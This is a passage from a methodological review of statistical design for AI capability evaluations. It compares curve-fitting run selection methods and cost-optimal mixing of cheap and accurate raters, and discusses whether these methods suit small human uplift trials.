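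Li and colleagues tested SL² on 65 curves in eight groups, with between 36 and 2,702 possible runs per group. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average result. They counted any score below −1 as −1. The table averages their results over the eight groups. The three budgets are 1%, 5% and 10% of the cost of all the runs for six groups, and 20%, 35% and 50% for the other two.

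| How runs were chosen | Lowest budget | Middle budget | Highest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| D-optimal | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| V-optimal for the target region | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Formal design clearly beats the simple rules here. Most of the gain comes from using the fitted curve at all to choose runs, since even the D-optimal method, which tries to estimate the whole curve, does far better than random choice. The V-optimal method aims at the target region, which adds a smaller improvement at every budget. SL² adds little more on average, though it can help when several curves fit the early results. In one such case, SL² reached 0.71 within 5% of the budget, compared with 0.57 for the V-optimal method and 0.16 for the D-optimal one.

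Fitting the curve to every available run averages only 0.71, less than SL² achieves with a fraction of the runs. Li and colleagues explain that if the formula for the curve is slightly wrong, many small runs can pull the fitted curve away from the large ones. Dropping the cheaper half of the runs doesn't solve this, since a fit to the rest averages 0.61. Evaluators with many old trials of weak models should therefore check whether leaving some out changes the crossing score.

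SL² can fail if results change abruptly beyond the range of the pilot runs and the chosen formula cannot represent the change. The jump in success on the harder attack chains in the UK cyber trial suggests that dangerous capabilities could behave this way. SL² also looks only one step ahead. At the 1% budget, every method scored −1 on the group with only 36 possible runs, the group closest in size to what evaluators could assemble from trials.

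### Mixing cheap and accurate ratings

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) divides a budget between two ways of rating the same answers to estimate a single average, such as how often one model's answers beat another's. A cheap rater, usually a small AI model, judges every answer. A more accurate and expensive rater, such as a person or a larger model, judges a random share *p* of them. The average difference between the two raters on that share corrects the cheap rater's overall average, so the estimate has no systematic bias even if the cheap rater does.

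Let *c* be the cost of a cheap rating and *C* the cost of an accurate one. Let *V* be the variance of the accurate ratings and *E* the average squared difference between the two raters. The best fixed share is

**p = √[(c / C) × E / (V − E)]**

If *E* is close to *V* or above it, the cheap rater doesn't help and the accurate one should judge everything. Suppose an accurate rating costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, and the accurate ratings are half yes and half no, so *V* is 0.25. If the raters disagree on 5% of answers, *p* is 5%, and the evaluation costs 29% as much as getting the same precision from accurate ratings alone. If they disagree on 20%, *p* rises to 20% and the cost to 88%, so a mediocre cheap rater saves little.

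Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive an *active* policy that uses the accurate rater more often where the cheap one is likely to be wrong. The probability that the accurate rater judges an answer is proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error, so an answer with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to be sent to the accurate rater. Above a threshold of expected error, the accurate rater judges every answer.

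In a comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, with a larger AI model as the "accurate" rater, the active policy needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 percentage points. Its settings were learned from comparisons between other models. Without such data, the researchers estimated the settings by having the accurate rater judge the first 200 answers, and the improvement was smaller.

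The active policy was often only slightly better than the best fixed share, because the cheap rater was not very good at detecting its own errors. The fixed share gave a substantial improvement in every experiment. It's a sensible default for evaluators with little data on where their cheap rater fails.

The method could help with grading. An automated grader could mark every virology protocol, and experts could mark a random share. In a trial with 20 participants the saving would be small, because recruiting and supervising people costs far more than grading, and 20 protocols are too few to learn the method's settings. The method would be more useful when models write protocols alone, because evaluators can then produce hundreds cheaply.

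### Would it work for uplift trials?

None of these tests compared formal design with an experienced evaluator's choice of models. They show that formal design beats random choice and some crude rules, which is easier than beating a person who knows the field. On a single score, a person who spreads the studies around a rough guess of the threshold will probably do almost as well as the formula.

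No preprint on uplift trials seems to use formal design to choose its models. Vaccaro and colleagues come closest, with a plan to forecast uplift from benchmark scores. Their plan includes a rule for when a new model needs a trial, but doesn't specify which older models should supply the data.

Advice on running uplift trials focuses on making each trial reliable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for claims of a new effect and suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At that threshold, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations requires about 220 people per group. At the earlier prices of $200,000 per model and $10,000 per pair, it would cost about $2.4 million, most of the $2.8 million that could otherwise pay for four or five smaller trials. The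 strict threshold makes sense for establishing that one model has an effect, but fitting a curve requires trials of several models. The guidelines also recommend reporting results in consistent units so that others can combine them, which would help anyone fitting a curve.

In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) also apply formal methods to expensive human ratings, but their aim is to rank the best translation models correctly. They decide which model raters should assess next, and prove that under certain assumptions they should choose each model with a probability proportional to one divided by its current rank. With four models, the leader would get 48% of the ratings and the last 12%. This is a principled way to concentrate on the strongest model. It suits a competition, but an evaluator looking for a threshold would favour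 the models closest to it, wherever they rank.

The biggest obstacle to using these methods for uplift trials is the small number of studies. A quarter of 47 models is 12, but a quarter of ten accessible models is two or three, and the number of studies per unknown in the curve is what matters. Ruan and colleagues used 12 models to estimate about four unknowns, or three models for each. SL² starts with the cheapest 2.5 runs per unknown before applying its selection rule. At that rate, a straight line would need five trials, close to the whole budget for anchor studies, and a four-parameter S-shaped curve would need ten.

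Much of the saving in the two 2026 studies may come from using small models, which are cheap to train and test. An uplift trial wouldn't save on participants this way, because they cost the same whether they use a weak model or a strong one.

Uplift trials are also much noisier than benchmarks. The score of a model that gets half of 1,000 benchmark questions right has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 8 for an uplift trial with 32 people per group. Matching the benchmark's precision would take about 800 people per group. Noise doesn't change which models are best for fitting a straight line, but even the best choice may leave an estimate too imprecise to use. A method that adjusts after each result would also often be reacting to chance.

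In the benchmark studies, every model takes the same test under nearly the same conditions. Uplift trials have changed their tasks, time limits and participants from one round to the next, and no choice of models can compensate for that. Even with a fixed test, the relationship may change over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that four of their six curves stayed stable, but the maths curve kept rising. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated achievable score on hard maths problems rose from 0.03 at the start of their data to 0.94 at the end. Evaluators should therefore reserve some trials for checking whether an old anchor still holds. A formula designed for a fixed curve would not include these checks.

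Formal methods look most useful where evaluators have several benchmarks. Vaccaro and colleagues' forecast gives each benchmark its own weight, so five benchmarks would require at least five trials for a unique answer. Evaluators could first combine the benchmarks into one or two measures, as Ruan and colleagues did, using cheap scores from dozens of models. They would then have only two or three unknowns to estimate from four to six trials, and could use the formula to check whether their chosen models were too alike to separate the measures. But the combined measures could leave out a narrow skill that matters for the threat, because they reflect what varies most across benchmarks rather than what predicts harm.

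Formal design also needs a number to predict. The descriptive studies that Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer aren't designed to produce one, and red-team exercises often end in an expert judgement. Evaluators could ask the experts to score every model on the same scale, but would then have to check that different experts use it the same way.

Researchers could test formal design on existing human trial data without recruiting new participants. Merali's experiment with translators covered 13 models, which give 715 possible sets of four. Researchers could fit a curve to each set, predict the results for the other nine models, and see how the formula's chosen set ranks. They could also ask a few experienced evaluators to pick four models before seeing any results, which would be the first direct comparison between the formula and choosing by hand. Translation is much easier than laboratory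 work, so better predictions from the formula's set in translation wouldn't guarantee better predictions in biology. But if the formula's set predicted no better than the evaluators' sets with 13 models and hundreds of participants, the formula would be unlikely to help much with six small trials.
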